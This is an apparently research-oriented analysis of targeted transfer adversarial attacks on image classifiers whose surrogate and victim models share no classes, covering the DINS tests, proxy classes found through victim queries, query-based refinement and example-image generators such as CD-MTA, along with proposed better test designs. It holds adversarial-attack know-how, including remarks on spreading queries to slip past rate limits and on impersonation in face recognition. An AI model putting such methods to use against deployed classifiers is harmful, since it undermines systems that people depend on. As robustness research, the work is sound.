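In Test 1, an attacker who wants the victim to output "big-cat" can use a surrogate that has classes for tabbies and Siamese cats. For "large-vehicle" (ambulances, school buses, tow trucks), the surrogate has classes for jeeps and pickups. Some classes in one group would ordinarily belong to a class in the other. Beetles and butterflies are insects, but the "insect" super-class in group A contains only flies, bees, ants, grasshoppers and crickets. "No shared classes" here means only that no ImageNet class is in both groups.

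In Test 2, all four kinds of dog are in group A, and all the cats and road vehicles are in group B. To get "house-cat", the attacker has to use dogs or something even less similar. Other targets have fairly close relatives among the surrogate's classes, which include beetles and other insects, which resemble spiders, and trains, which resemble trucks and buses in many ways.

Inkawhich and colleagues call Test 1 "intuitively" more promising for the attacker and Test 2 "intuitively" harder, but they did not measure the overlap in either. A crude measure is the number of same-family pairs of super-classes that the split separates. The first five rows of the table contain 26 same-family pairs. Test 1 separates 17 of them and Test 2 separates 10, which matches the intended order. But a random split would separate about 13, so Test 2 is only slightly harder than average by this measure. The same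 30 super-classes allow a much harder split. If group A had all the dogs, reptiles and arthropods plus three of the unrelated super-classes, and group B had the rest, the split would separate none of the 26 pairs.

The count also depends heavily on how families are defined. If dogs and cats are one family of furry carnivores, there are 34 pairs, with 21 on opposite sides in Test 1 and 18 in Test 2, so the two tests look almost equally difficult. Finding out whether a spaniel class helps a network imitate a tabby takes an experiment, not just a comparison of class names.

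### What else differs between the tests

Inkawhich and colleagues found that targeted attacks generally did worse in Test 2, and they attribute this to the smaller overlap. They may well be right, but going from Test 1 to Test 2 also swaps seven super-classes in each group, so both models have to learn a new task.

This is hard to avoid when the pool of super-classes is fixed. Suppose every pair of super-classes has a similarity score. Add up the scores for pairs within A, pairs within B and pairs that straddle the split:

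$$S_{AA} + S_{BB} + S_{AB} = \text{constant}.$$

The total doesn't depend on how the tester divides the classes, so lowering the similarity between the groups, $S_{AB}$, has to raise the similarity within at least one of them. At least one model then has more look-alike classes to tell apart. In the simple count above, the related pairs inside group A rise from 4 in Test 1 to 13 in Test 2, while those inside group B fall from 5 to 3. The Test 2 surrogates use much of their capacity to distinguish between kinds of dog and between kinds of arthropod, and the features needed for those tasks may be less useful against a victim that does neither.

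The victims' task changed too. All six architectures are less accurate in Test 2, averaging 94.5% against 96.2% in Test 1. This is the opposite of what the count of related pairs would suggest, another sign that the count is only a rough guide. A victim that is worse at separating its own classes is probably easier to fool, so the lower success in Test 2 could understate the effect of overlap. A less suitable surrogate would make it overstate the effect. These two tests alone can't show which matters more.

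Researchers met the same difficulty well before DINS, when they studied how to reuse trained networks. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues trained a network on half of the ImageNet classes, copied its early layers into a new network and trained the remaining layers on the other half. To make the two tasks dissimilar, they put 551 classes of man-made things in one half and 449 classes of natural things in the other. The networks that classified natural things were more accurate. Yosinski and colleagues note that this could be because there were fewer classes, because the task was easier, or both.

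There is also only one split at each level. The number of ways to choose 15 super-classes out of 30 is

$$\binom{30}{15} = 155{,}117{,}520.$$

Test 2 is described as having all the dogs in A and all the cats and road vehicles in B, but $\binom{22}{11} = 705{,}432$ different splits fit that description. Each success rate is based on 3,300 images, so the standard error from sampling images is at most about 0.9 percentage points. That error doesn't measure how much the result would change with a different split, such as one where monkeys and mustelids swapped places. Testing six victims doesn't measure this either, because all six learned the same 15 classes.

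A related experiment suggests that the choice of classes can matter a good deal. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) gave the surrogate and victim the same number of classes and the same number of training images. They varied how many classes the two models shared and drew the classes at random five times for each setting. Results varied more between draws when the models shared fewer classes, both on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes, of which each model learned 50) and on Mini-ImageNet (larger images, also in 100 classes). A single draw is therefore least reliable when the models share the fewest classes, which is the setting closest to DINS.

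As the number of shared classes rose, average success tended to fall on CIFAR-100 (a correlation of −0.31) and to rise on Mini-ImageNet (0.22). Richards and colleagues can't explain this. With an attack that randomly hid some of the surrogate's classes while computing each perturbation, the number of shared classes made almost no difference to success, so the effect of a split also depends on the attack.

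Unlike DINS, these experiments use untargeted attacks, a perturbation limit of 0.3 instead of the usual 16/255 (about 0.06), and attacked images that always come from classes both models were trained on. The experiments therefore never reach zero shared classes, and the growing spread is only a warning about what might happen there.

### Measuring overlap before the attack

A tester could replace the intuitive ranking with a measurement made before any attack. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* does this for a different purpose, testing how well a network's features work on classes it never trained on. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (2020) ranks thousands of additional ImageNet categories by their similarity to the standard 1,000 and groups them into five levels. The score is Lin similarity, which uses the WordNet hierarchy:

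$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{2 \log p(m)}{\log p(a) + \log p(b)}.$$

Here $m$ is the most specific concept that includes both $a$ and $b$, and $p(\cdot)$ is how often a concept, or anything below it in the hierarchy, occurs in a reference collection, so more general concepts have higher $p$. As an invented example, suppose "snake" and "lizard" each account for 1 in 1,000 occurrences and "reptile" for 1 in 100. Their similarity is then $2 \times 2/(3+3)$, or 0.67. If $m$ were instead "animal", at 1 in 10, it would be 0.33.

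For each new category, the benchmark takes the highest similarity to any of the 1,000 known ones. A class split could use the same rule, averaged over the victim's classes:

$$O(A \to B) = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{b \in B} \max_{a \in A} \text{sim}(a,b).$$

The maximum suits a targeted attack because the attacker needs only one good substitute for each target class. A tester could compute this score for thousands of splits in minutes, choose some with high, medium and low overlap, and publish the scores with the class lists. This is a proposal, and no attack benchmark seems to grade its splits this way yet.

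WordNet organizes classes by meaning, so it can miss visual similarity. An orange and a basketball are far apart in its hierarchy but have a similar shape and color, and both DINS tests put fruit in group A and sports balls in group B. A second proposal is to measure similarity in the features of an independent network. The tester would run images of each super-class through that network, average the features, and compute the cosine similarity between the averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The network should be neither the surrogate nor the victim, because the overlap score would then include part of the result it is meant to predict. Even an independent network may favor feature-space attacks, because it probably learned features similar to the ones those attacks use. Using both measures would show which splits depend on how similarity is defined.

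For a third measure, the tester can freeze the surrogate, replace its last layer, and train only the new layer on the victim's classes. High accuracy means the features learned from group A are also useful for group B. *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* (2020) compares this kind of score with how well attacks transfer, and the same experiment shows how to control overlap.

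### Holding the victim fixed

In that experiment, the victim is a ResNet-18 trained on the vehicles in STL-10, a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles. The surrogates are five more ResNet-18s, each trained on a subset of CIFAR-10 with a different proportion of animals and vehicles. Because the victim never changes, a difference in transfer can't come from a harder or easier victim task.

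The results are $\alpha_1$ scores, not success rates. $\alpha_1$ compares how far the surrogate's perturbation moves the victim's output with how far a perturbation computed directly on the victim would move it. A score of 1 means the transfer attack is as strong as the direct one. When the surrogate's data was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% similar to the victim's, $\alpha_1$ was 0.310, 0.318, 0.338, 0.337 and 0.358, respectively. Over the same range, accuracy after retraining the last layer rose much more, from 45.0% to 81.8%.

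Transfer increased overall, but only slightly and not at every step. For individual images, the correlation between the two quantities was close to zero (−0.06). Each level had only one surrogate, so the small differences could be partly due to chance. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 also have vehicle classes in common, so every surrogate trained on any vehicles shared classes with the victim. Only the surrogate at 0% resembles the one in a class-split environment.

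Doing the same with DINS would require more super-classes. With a pool of 30, choosing 15 for group B leaves exactly 15 for group A, so group A can't vary while group B stays fixed. The other 850 ImageNet classes could supply more. A tester could keep the Test 1 victims, which were trained on terriers, retrievers and big cats, and train one pair of surrogates on other dogs, cats and vehicles and another on furniture, buildings and food. The surrogates' tasks would still differ, so the tester should choose groups with about the same internal similarity and check that the surrogates reach about the same accuracy. This design is also a proposal, at least for groups with no class in common.

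When the victim has to change, a baseline can help. Yosinski and colleagues copied layers between networks trained on the same half of ImageNet, as well as between networks trained on different halves, which showed how much performance dropped even when the classes stayed the same. For attacks, the equivalent is a surrogate trained on group B. The Restricted-ImageNet experiment included one, but DINS doesn't. If the B-to-B attack also did worse in Test 2, overlap would not explain all of the difference between the tests.

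### Swapping the groups and drawing more splits

Swapping A and B is another way to check whether a result depends on one victim's task. The similarity between the groups, $S_{AB}$, stays the same, but the score based on the best match can change. If Test 2 is harder in both directions, the particular victim task is less likely to be the reason. Inkawhich and colleagues swapped the groups in the Restricted-ImageNet experiment, but they report DINS results only from A to B.

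*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) takes this furthest, though for detectors of faked media. It uses each of 60 detectors as both surrogate and victim, which gives $60 \times 59 = 3{,}540$ ordered pairs for each attack. Transfer was stronger between detectors with the same architecture or training data. The paper warns that a low success rate from one surrogate, or even an average over many, can hide weaknesses that another surrogate would expose.

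Drawing several splits at each level also has precedents. Yosinski and colleagues used four random divisions of ImageNet into 500 and 500 classes, in both directions, and Richards and colleagues used five draws per setting. Random draws alone would not produce many hard tests, because related classes tend to land on both sides. Yosinski and colleagues point out that ImageNet has 13 kinds of cat, and each half gets six or seven on average. In a random split of the DINS super-classes, all four kinds of dog fall on the same side only about 10% of the time. A tester who wants several hard splits should therefore measure the overlap first, then draw at random from the splits whose overlap is within a chosen range.

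Training is the main use of compute. A DINS model trains on about 97,500 of ImageNet's 1.28 million images, so training one takes about 7.6% of the compute of a full ImageNet run with the same number of passes through the data. The estimates below ignore differences between architectures and leave out the compute for the attacks.

| Design | Models to train | Equivalent full ImageNet runs |
|---|---|---|
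| DINS as built, both tests | 16 | 1.2 |
| WordNet overlap scores | none | 0 |
| Another group A for an existing group B | 2 more | 0.15 |
| Baseline surrogates trained on B, both tests | 4 more | 0.3 |
| Swapping A and B in both tests | 16 more | 1.2 |
| Five splits per level, in both directions | 160 in total | 12 |

FDA's auxiliary models add to this. With 15 classes and four layers in each of two surrogates, the attack could need up to 120 of them for each new group A, plus those for choosing the layers. Larger designs soon require a lot of compute. Richards and colleagues used 312.5 GPU hours for training on CIFAR-100 alone and estimated that their full study would take about 40,000 on ImageNet.

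A tester limited to the original total of 16 models could make four splits and train a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 on both groups of classes in each, instead of training two surrogates and six victims on each of two splits. Every model could then serve as surrogate in one direction and victim in the other. This test would cover fewer architectures but would include two splits per difficulty level, each tested in both directions. Two splits are still too few to estimate the variation well, but the tester could at least see whether the gap between the levels is larger than the gap between two splits of supposedly equal difficulty. Inkawhich and colleagues encourage others to build more environments from the same super-classes.

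## Asking for a class the surrogate does not have

Suppose an attacker wants a DINS Test 1 victim to output "snake". The surrogate has no snake class, so neither TMIM nor FDA can target it directly. A targeted test with disjoint classes therefore needs an extra step that turns the victim's class into an objective the attacker can optimise on the surrogate.

Researchers have published two ways to target a class the surrogate does not have. In the paper that introduced DINS, Inkawhich and colleagues replace the target class with a related class from the surrogate's label space, called the proxy class, which they find by submitting ordinary photographs to the victim. More recent attacks don't query the victim. They train a generator that takes an example photograph of the target class as input, so the attacker must have one.

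### Finding a proxy class

To find proxy classes, the attacker runs photographs of the surrogate's classes through the victim. The victim has no correct answer for any of them, but an ordinary classifier can't answer "none of these", so it returns one of its own classes anyway. The attacker records the answers in a class correspondence matrix, with a row for each surrogate class and a column for each victim class. If $X_i$ is the set of photographs of surrogate class $i$ and $v$ is the victim, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

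$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{|X_i|}\sum_{x \in X_i} \mathbb{1}\left[v(x) = j\right].$$

In the invented example below, the attacker submits 100 photographs from each of three surrogate classes, for a total of 300 queries. The entries are percentages.

| Surrogate class | Victim: snake | Victim: big-cat | Victim: computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| lizard | 88 | 9 | 3 |
| house-cat | 12 | 82 | 6 |
| drinkware | 41 | 24 | 35 |

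Each row adds up to 100. To choose a proxy, the attacker takes the largest entry in the target class's column, which gives lizard for "snake" and house-cat for "big-cat". For "computer", the largest entry is drinkware, but the victim labels drinkware "snake" more often than "computer", so an attack that pushes an image towards drinkware could easily produce the label "snake" instead. This method always gives a proxy, even when none of the surrogate's classes is a good one.

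The attack then runs as before, but with the proxy class in place of the target class. TMIM lowers the surrogate's cross-entropy to "lizard", and FDA uses auxiliary models that recognise lizard features. Inkawhich and colleagues compute each perturbation on the ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 surrogates together, using four layers of each for FDA, without the +xent term. The attack succeeds only if the victim outputs "snake", a class that the optimisation does not use.

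The DINS matrices mostly match what a person would guess. In Test 1, the dogs, cats and vehicles in one group correspond to those in the other. In Test 2, insects and beetles correspond to "spider", and trains and boats to "large-vehicle". Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that related classes correspond because they share broad features, such as the thin jointed legs of beetles and spiders, and textures, such as the scales of lizards and snakes.

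The pattern is also similar across victim architectures. For each test, the paper shows matrices for a ResNet-34, a DenseNet-169 and a VGG-19, and the strong entries are in much the same places. An attacker who has filled in the matrix once may therefore not need to refill it if the victim's owner switches to another architecture. However, this evidence comes from comparing three plots per test by eye, without a numerical measure of agreement. All three victims in each test were also trained on the same photographs, so a victim trained on different photographs of the same classes might give a different matrix.

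### Why a strong match can still fail

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked the eleven strongest pairs in the VGG-19 matrix for Test 1. Even with FDA, four pairs averaged a targeted success rate below 25%, and boat as a proxy for "large-vehicle" reached only 2.1%. They conclude that strong correspondence doesn't guarantee success.

One possible reason is that the matrix records only which class the victim chooses, not how confident it is. The Test 1 victims must give every image one of 15 labels, even a photograph of a boat. If "large-vehicle" is merely the least unsuitable label, the victim may choose it most of the time with little confidence. An attacker who can see the victim's probabilities could fill in the matrix with their averages instead, which would separate confident matches from forced ones.

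A photograph of a boat has a hull, water and a horizon, and any of these may lead the victim to label it "large-vehicle". A perturbation that imitates a boat adds the features the surrogate uses to recognise boats, within 16/255, to a picture of something else. Those need not be the features that made the victim group boats with trucks. This is only a possible explanation, since the experiments don't identify which features mattered.

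The paper also proposes that strong correspondence is necessary for reliable success. It gives the example of using bird as a proxy for "big-game", where it sees "no reason to expect" a high success rate because the two classes hardly correspond. This is plausible, but the experiments can't test it because they include only pairs with strong matrix entries. A tester could attack all $15 \times 15 = 225$ combinations of target and proxy in one DINS environment and plot the success rate against the matrix entry. With about 3,300 images per combination, this would require roughly 740,000 perturbations per attack but no new surrogates or victims. The plot would show whether weak pairs ever work and how often the largest entry in a column identifies the best proxy.

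### Counting the queries

Filling in the matrix takes queries, so a "no-query" label on an attack that uses it needs qualifying. For DINS, the matrix requires only "a limited amount of data" from each surrogate class, according to the paper. If the attacker used all 250 validation images for each of the 15 classes, the matrix would take 3,750 queries.

A larger label space makes the matrix far more expensive. Inkawhich and colleagues also attacked models trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes such as campsites and bookshops in 365 classes, using surrogates trained on ImageNet. They built the matrix by passing the whole ImageNet validation set through one Places365 model. With 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, this comes to 50,000 queries. (The paper calls the model a DenseNet-169, but the DenseNet among its victims is a DenseNet-161, so this is probably a slip.)

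All of these are clean images that the attacker submits before the attack and can spread over weeks, so a limit on how fast each user can submit images would slow this down but not necessarily stop it. Inkawhich and colleagues call building the matrix an "offline" step and describe the attack that follows as a pure transfer attack. A more complete description of the Places365 test would be that it uses 50,000 clean queries before the attack and none during it.

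Whether 50,000 queries is a lot depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter. The Places365 experiment used 20 target-proxy pairs with 5,000 images each, so for each victim, one matrix was used for 100,000 perturbations per attack method, or half a query per perturbation. An attacker with one photograph and one target class would need all 50,000 queries for a single perturbation if they built the full matrix.

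Such an attacker doesn't need the full matrix. The correspondences are mostly intuitive, so the attacker could pick a dozen plausible proxies and submit 20 photographs of each, for 240 queries. With 20 photographs, an entry whose true value is 60% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish it from an entry of 10%, but not from one of 50%.

Inkawhich and colleagues add that an attentive attacker might guess the proxy without any queries. The published results don't test this claim, because all the pairs came from the matrix. A test would have to fix the guesses before anyone looked at the matrix. For DINS, the pairs came from the VGG-19 victim alone, so the results on the other five victims still show that one model's outputs can be used to attack another.

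The tester runs every clean image through the victim to remove those it misclassifies. These runs shouldn't count as queries by the attacker, who learns nothing from them and could attack without them.

### Allowing queries during the attack

Inkawhich and colleagues also measured how much the attack improves if the attacker can keep querying the victim. They run 10 iterations of TMIM or FDA towards the proxy class, then switch to the Random Gradient Free method (RGF). RGF shifts the image slightly in random directions and uses the changes in the victim's output to estimate the gradient. This stage aims at the real target class instead of the proxy, and continues until the attack succeeds or reaches 5,000 queries.

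In its usual form, RGF also requires the attacker to see the victim's score for the target class, while the matrix requires only the predicted class. The transfer attack and the extended one therefore differ in the type of output they need as well as in the number of queries.

The table gives targeted success rates, in percent, after 0, 500 and 1,000 queries per image for four of the eight published pairs. In the "queries alone" column, the attack starts from the clean image.

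| Target (proxy) | Queries alone | TMIM start | FDA start |
|---|---|---|---|
| large-vehicle (small-vehicle), Test 1 | 0 / 4 / 17 | 6 / 20 / 42 | 65 / 80 / 88 |
| spider (insect), Test 2 | 0 / 11 / 34 | 7 / 24 / 49 | 44 / 63 / 76 |
| mustelids (monkey), Test 2 | 0 / 12 / 30 | 9 / 31 / 55 | 24 / 61 / 81 |
| house-cat (dog-spaniel), Test 2 | 0 / 15 / 43 | 5 / 21 / 45 | 22 / 55 / 76 |

Even when the FDA perturbation doesn't reach the target, it usually leaves the image in a much better starting position for queries. For "mustelids", FDA fails on 76% of images before any queries, but about half of those failures (37% of all images) succeed within the next 500 queries. Queries alone succeed on only 12% of images within 500 queries. A TMIM start is less dependable. For "house-cat", it is only two percentage points ahead of queries alone after 1,000 queries.

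Allowing queries makes the attack stronger but the test less informative about transfer. With the FDA start, success rates for the eight pairs range from 22% to 65% without queries and from 76% to 89% after 1,000 queries, so most of the difference between a good proxy and a poor one disappears. A tester who wants to know how well the surrogate's features transfer should report the zero-query score separately.

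The attack also takes far more queries in total than the few thousand needed for a DINS matrix. With a budget of 1,000 queries per image, attacking 3,300 images could take up to 3.3 million queries for each target class and victim, though the real number is lower because the attack stops when it succeeds.

### Giving the attack an example image

In the other approach, the attacker trains a generator that takes two inputs, the photograph to alter and something that represents the target. After training, the attacker can request a new target by changing the second input, without having to name one of the surrogate's classes. Three recent generators show how much the choice of that input matters.

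CGNC (2024) specifies the target class with text. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to convert the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name into a list of numbers. In principle, this lets the attacker request any class that has a name, without a photograph. GAKer (2024) uses a photograph of the target class instead. A trainable network processes the image to be altered. The surrogate, whose weights stay fixed, processes the target photograph, and the generator uses features from the end of the surrogate.

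Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, argue that both generators depend too heavily on what they learned about the classes in training. Their own attack, CD-MTA (Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack), also takes a target photograph, but compares images at a middle layer of the surrogate, where the features still record what is where in the picture. It works in four steps:

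1. A single encoder network turns both photographs into grids of features.
2. A second module adjusts the features of the image to be altered, position by position, according to those of the target photograph.
3. A decoder turns the result into a perturbation.
4. The attack adds the perturbation to the image, smooths the result slightly and clips it to within 16/255 of the original.

Training adjusts the generator to make the altered image $x'$ resemble the target photograph $x_t$ in two sets of features, the surrogate's at layer $\ell$ and those of the generator's own encoder $E$:

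$$L = 10\left[1 - \cos\left(f_\ell(x'), f_\ell(x_t)\right)\right] + \left[1 - \cos\left(E(x'), E(x_t)\right)\right].$$

The loss would be zero if both matched perfectly. The formula contains no class labels or probabilities, so the attacker can request a class that did not appear in the generator's training.

Without the surrogate's term, a generator trained with a VGG-19 surrogate succeeds less than 0.4% of the time against every model in the test. Removing the encoder's term has a much smaller effect, lowering success against a ResNet-152 from 30.3% to 27.2%. Gonçalves and colleagues also compared layers of a ResNet-50 surrogate. On ImageNet, a middle-to-late layer with a 14 by 14 feature grid worked best. The surrogate's final class scores worked less well, much as the last layers did for FDA.

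Comparing features position by position makes the attack depend on the particular photograph. If the target photograph has a snake in the lower left corner, the training loss rewards snake-like features in the same corner of the altered image. Gonçalves and colleagues draw the pairs at random and report the average. A tester could also attack each image with several photographs of the same target and report how much the result varies, since a real attacker might have only one photograph or be able to choose the best of many.

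### Training on 200 classes and requesting the other 800

To test requests for new classes, Gonçalves and colleagues follow a split that GAKer introduced. They train the generator on 200 ImageNet classes and then request the other 800. From each training class, they keep the 325 photographs with the lowest classification loss, which gives 65,000 images. They train CGNC on the same classes and images.

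The table shows targeted success rates, in percent, averaged over the 800 classes, with a VGG-19 as the surrogate. The first row gives the rates for the attack on the surrogate itself. DeiT is a vision transformer, and the other models are convolutional networks. These figures come from the first version of the paper, which the group has since revised and retitled.

| Model under attack | CD-MTA | GAKer | CGNC |
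|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (the surrogate) | 62.9 | 43.3 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 30.3 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| EfficientNet | 41.5 | 15.0 | 1.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| DeiT | 12.1 | 10.2 | 0.2 |

CD-MTA has the highest success rate in every row, but its lead varies a lot. Against the ResNet-152, it succeeds almost six times as often as GAKer, while against DeiT and Inception-v3 the two are fairly close. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, both do better against the ResNet-152, at 56.9% for CD-MTA and 23.1% for GAKer.

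The surrogate's row helps explain the failures. CGNC reaches only 3.7% even on the surrogate, the model that guided its training, so most of its attacks fail to produce the requested class even without transfer. GAKer does fairly well on the surrogate but keeps only an eighth of that success against the ResNet-152, where CD-MTA keeps about half, so GAKer's main problem with this pair is transfer. This difference is a good reason to report the surrogate's score, as long as the tester leaves it out of the average over victims.

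The class name given to CGNC has some effect on the victim's answer, although far too little to be useful. A generator that produced the same perturbation for every target could average at most $1/800$, or 0.125%, success over 800 targets. CGNC scores 0.84%, about seven times that limit. C-GSP, an older generator that takes a class label as its input and has no information about a new label, scores 0.10% against the ResNet-152.

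#### Where the misclassified images go

Gonçalves and colleagues suspected that CGNC and GAKer steer images towards the classes they trained on even when asked for a new one. To check, they generated 40,000 adversarial examples per attack using only the 800 new classes, kept those that the victim misclassified, and counted how many it assigned to the 200 training classes. The share was about 30% for CGNC and GAKer, about 20% for random noise, and close to the random-noise share for CD-MTA. If errors fell evenly across all 1,000 classes, the share would be roughly 20%.

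The extra ten points are good evidence that the two generators favour their training classes, but this bias can't account for most of their failures. Suppose a fraction $w$ of misclassified images go to a training class because of the bias, and the rest scatter as they do under random noise. Then

$$w + 0.2\,(1 - w) = 0.3,$$

which gives $w = 0.125$, or one image in eight. Most of the misclassified images ended up in one of the 800 new classes, usually the wrong one. Gonçalves and colleagues write that the two attacks ignored the unfamiliar input and chose known classes "instead", which is stronger than these numbers support.

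The measure can also make a successful attack look less biased than it is. Every target is one of the 800 new classes, so every hit lowers the share of misclassified images that fall in the 200 training classes. If a third of an attack's misclassified images are hits and 30% of the rest fall in the training classes, the overall share is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 30\% = 20\%$, the same as for random noise. CD-MTA has many more hits than GAKer or CGNC against most of these models, so its low share doesn't show that its misses are unbiased. A better diagnostic would compare only the misses.

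#### What the generator's split leaves in place

The 200/800 split applies only to the generator. The surrogate and the victims had already learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Suya and colleagues grade an attack by the surrogate's training data, and by that rule the surrogate and victim share all their data and classes. The result shows that a generator can handle requests it never trained on, but not that an attacker can reach a class the surrogate lacks.

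Gonçalves and colleagues object that GAKer runs the target photograph through the surrogate at the time of the attack, so the features of a supposedly new class come from a network that learned to recognise it. CD-MTA uses its own encoder for that step and does not need the surrogate after training. But the surrogate's features also guided CD-MTA's training, and the surrogate had been trained on 1,000 classes, even though the generator was trained on images from only 200. CD-MTA's success rates are generally lower when it attacks models trained on other datasets, whose classes are mostly new to the surrogate as well.

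A tester could close this gap by training the surrogate on the same 200 classes as the generator. That takes about a fifth of the compute of a full ImageNet run, plus the generator's training, which took about 72 hours on one graphics card for CD-MTA. Comparing the result with the published setup on the same victims would show how much of CD-MTA's 30.3% depends on a surrogate that was trained on the target classes. Also training the victims on only the other 800 classes would create a true class-split environment.

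### Comparing the two approaches fairly

The proxy attack and the example-image attack assume different things about the attacker, and which is more realistic depends on the case. In face recognition, an example given by Gonçalves and colleagues, someone who wants to be mistaken for a particular person knows who that person is and can probably find a photograph. But if the victim returns only codes, such as "category 14", an attacker may not know what to photograph. A correspondence matrix still works, because the attacker only needs to see which of their own photographs the victim labels category 14.

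For their tests on other datasets, Gonçalves and colleagues take the target photographs from the victim dataset's evaluation images. They argue that this is fair because a useful classifier must recognise any good picture of the class. But a picture from the same dataset may be easier to use than one the attacker found elsewhere, since it probably shares the dataset's typical framing and backgrounds. Using photographs from another source would test this without retraining any model.

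A fair comparison could use DINS, with the surrogates and the generator both trained only on group A. The generator would get one photograph of a snake, and the proxy attack could use the same photograph without access to the victim. The attacker would run the photograph through the surrogate and, if the surrogate labelled it "lizard", use lizard as the proxy. This reverses the usual correspondence matrix by recording how the surrogate classifies the victim's classes, and it needs no queries to the victim. It may also choose worse proxies, because the victim may not classify as a snake what the surrogate classifies as a lizard. Running the proxy attack again with the proxy from the usual matrix would show how much querying the victim helps.

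## Scoring results on a class split

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked eleven target-proxy pairs in DINS Test 1 and ten in Test 2, all with strong entries in the class correspondence matrix. The table gives the error rate and the targeted success rate for each pair, averaged over the six victims. The last column is the targeted success rate divided by the error rate, which gives the share of the victims' errors that fall on the target class. All figures are percentages.

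| Test | Target (proxy) | TMIM, error / targeted | FDA, error / targeted | Errors on target, TMIM / FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog-any (dog-spaniel) | 27.6 / 13.8 | 75.4 / 69.2 | 50 / 92 |
| 1 | large-vehicle (small-vehicle) | 26.3 / 6.2 | 75.8 / 65.3 | 24 / 86 |
| 1 | snake (lizard) | 31.6 / 12.3 | 69.8 / 56.5 | 39 / 81 |
| 1 | big-cat (house-cat) | 29.8 / 11.3 | 74.1 / 54.1 | 38 / 73 |
| 1 | beetle (insect) | 29.6 / 8.1 | 68.0 / 32.0 | 27 / 47 |
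| 1 | crab (turtle) | 28.2 / 6.6 | 62.3 / 25.1 | 23 / 40 |
| 1 | crab (fish) | 25.9 / 5.8 | 61.3 / 25.0 | 22 / 41 |
| 1 | monkey (mustelids) | 25.0 / 4.5 | 63.4 / 13.7 | 18 / 22 |
| 1 | clothing (instrument) | 24.8 / 8.0 | 42.5 / 8.9 | 32 / 21 |
| 1 | beetle (spider) | 24.5 / 2.5 | 45.9 / 5.7 | 10 / 12 |
| 1 | large-vehicle (boat) | 25.2 / 1.1 | 59.9 / 2.1 | 4 / 4 |
| 2 | large-vehicle (train) | 29.5 / 8.1 | 60.8 / 44.8 | 27 / 74 |
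| 2 | spider (insect) | 28.2 / 7.0 | 55.7 / 44.4 | 25 / 80 |
| 2 | spider (beetle) | 26.4 / 5.0 | 50.7 / 27.8 | 19 / 55 |
| 2 | mustelids (monkey) | 27.3 / 8.9 | 58.9 / 24.3 | 33 / 41 |
| 2 | house-cat (dog-spaniel) | 26.0 / 5.1 | 59.7 / 22.5 | 20 / 38 |
| 2 | big-game (dog-retriever) | 24.3 / 1.5 | 59.8 / 18.4 | 6 / 31 |
| 2 | fungus (crab) | 29.4 / 2.5 | 55.7 / 8.8 | 9 / 16 |
| 2 | clothing (instrument) | 27.2 / 8.5 | 43.8 / 8.2 | 31 / 19 |
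| 2 | large-vehicle (boat) | 27.5 / 3.0 | 48.0 / 6.3 | 11 / 13 |
| 2 | fungus (fruit) | 25.5 / 2.2 | 51.7 / 5.6 | 9 / 11 |

FDA's targeted success ranges from 2.1% to 69.2% in Test 1 and from 5.6% to 44.8% in Test 2, while TMIM's never exceeds 13.8%. TMIM's error rate stays between 24% and 32% for every pair and averages 27.1% in both tests. Because this rate barely changes with the requested class, it probably reflects how easily the victims make mistakes on disturbed images and is weak evidence about the proxy.

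The top row follows a looser rule than the others. In Test 1, each of the surrogate's dog classes corresponds to both of the victim's, so Inkawhich and colleagues count the attack as a success if the victim outputs either "dog-terrier" or "dog-retriever". They argue that the attack targets the concept of a dog either way. That is reasonable, but if the hits split evenly between the two classes, counting only one would give a score of about 35% and put the pair fourth in Test 1 instead of first.

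### What the average hides

Test 2 is supposed to be harder, and how much harder it looks depends on how the results are summarised. The next table gives five summaries of FDA's targeted success.

| Summary | Test 1 (%) | Test 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all pairs | 32.5 | 21.1 |
| Median pair | 25.1 | 20.5 |
| Mean of the best four pairs | 61.3 | 35.3 |
| Mean of the remaining pairs | 16.1 | 11.6 |
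| Mean over targets, best proxy for each | 40.6 | 24.5 |

Most of the difference in difficulty between the tests comes from the best four pairs, where the gap is 26 points. The gap is less than five points for the median pair and for the remaining pairs. Test 1 has four pairs of close relatives (two kinds of dog, two road vehicles, two cats and two scaly reptiles), and FDA succeeds on more than half of the images for each pair. No pair in Test 2 comes close to that success rate.

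The dog-any rule alone accounts for about a third of the gap between the means. Without that pair, the Test 1 mean drops to 28.8% and the gap shrinks from 11.4 points to 7.7, while the median barely changes.

The choice of cut-off can hide or exaggerate the gap between tests. Inkawhich and colleagues call FDA's success "non-trivial" in 7 of 11 Test 1 pairs, where it reaches 25%, and in 6 of 10 Test 2 pairs, where it is "near or above 20%". The two fractions look about equal, but only 3 of the 10 Test 2 pairs reach 25%.

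Two pairs appear in both tests, and neither does clearly worse in Test 2. FDA's success rate goes from 8.9% to 8.2% for clothing (instrument) and from 2.1% to 6.3% for large-vehicle (boat). Because these pairs use the same ImageNet classes in both tests, they show the effect of changing only the surrounding classes better than the averages do. The rise for large-vehicle may be because the Test 1 victims also have a "train" class, which could have taken some of the images that the attack made more boat-like. In Test 2, the trains are among the surrogate's classes instead. Two pairs with such low success rates are limited evidence, but they fit the view that lower concept overlap mainly deprives the attacker of good proxies and does not weaken the attack for every pair.

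The last row of the table counts each target once, so it is the most relevant to an attacker who wants to know how many of the victim's classes can be attacked successfully. The eleven Test 1 pairs cover eight targets, because beetle, crab and large-vehicle each appear twice, and the ten Test 2 pairs cover seven. The row's figures are optimistic because they use the better proxy for each target, chosen after the results on the victims were known. They also leave out the seven or so victim classes in each test that nobody attacked.

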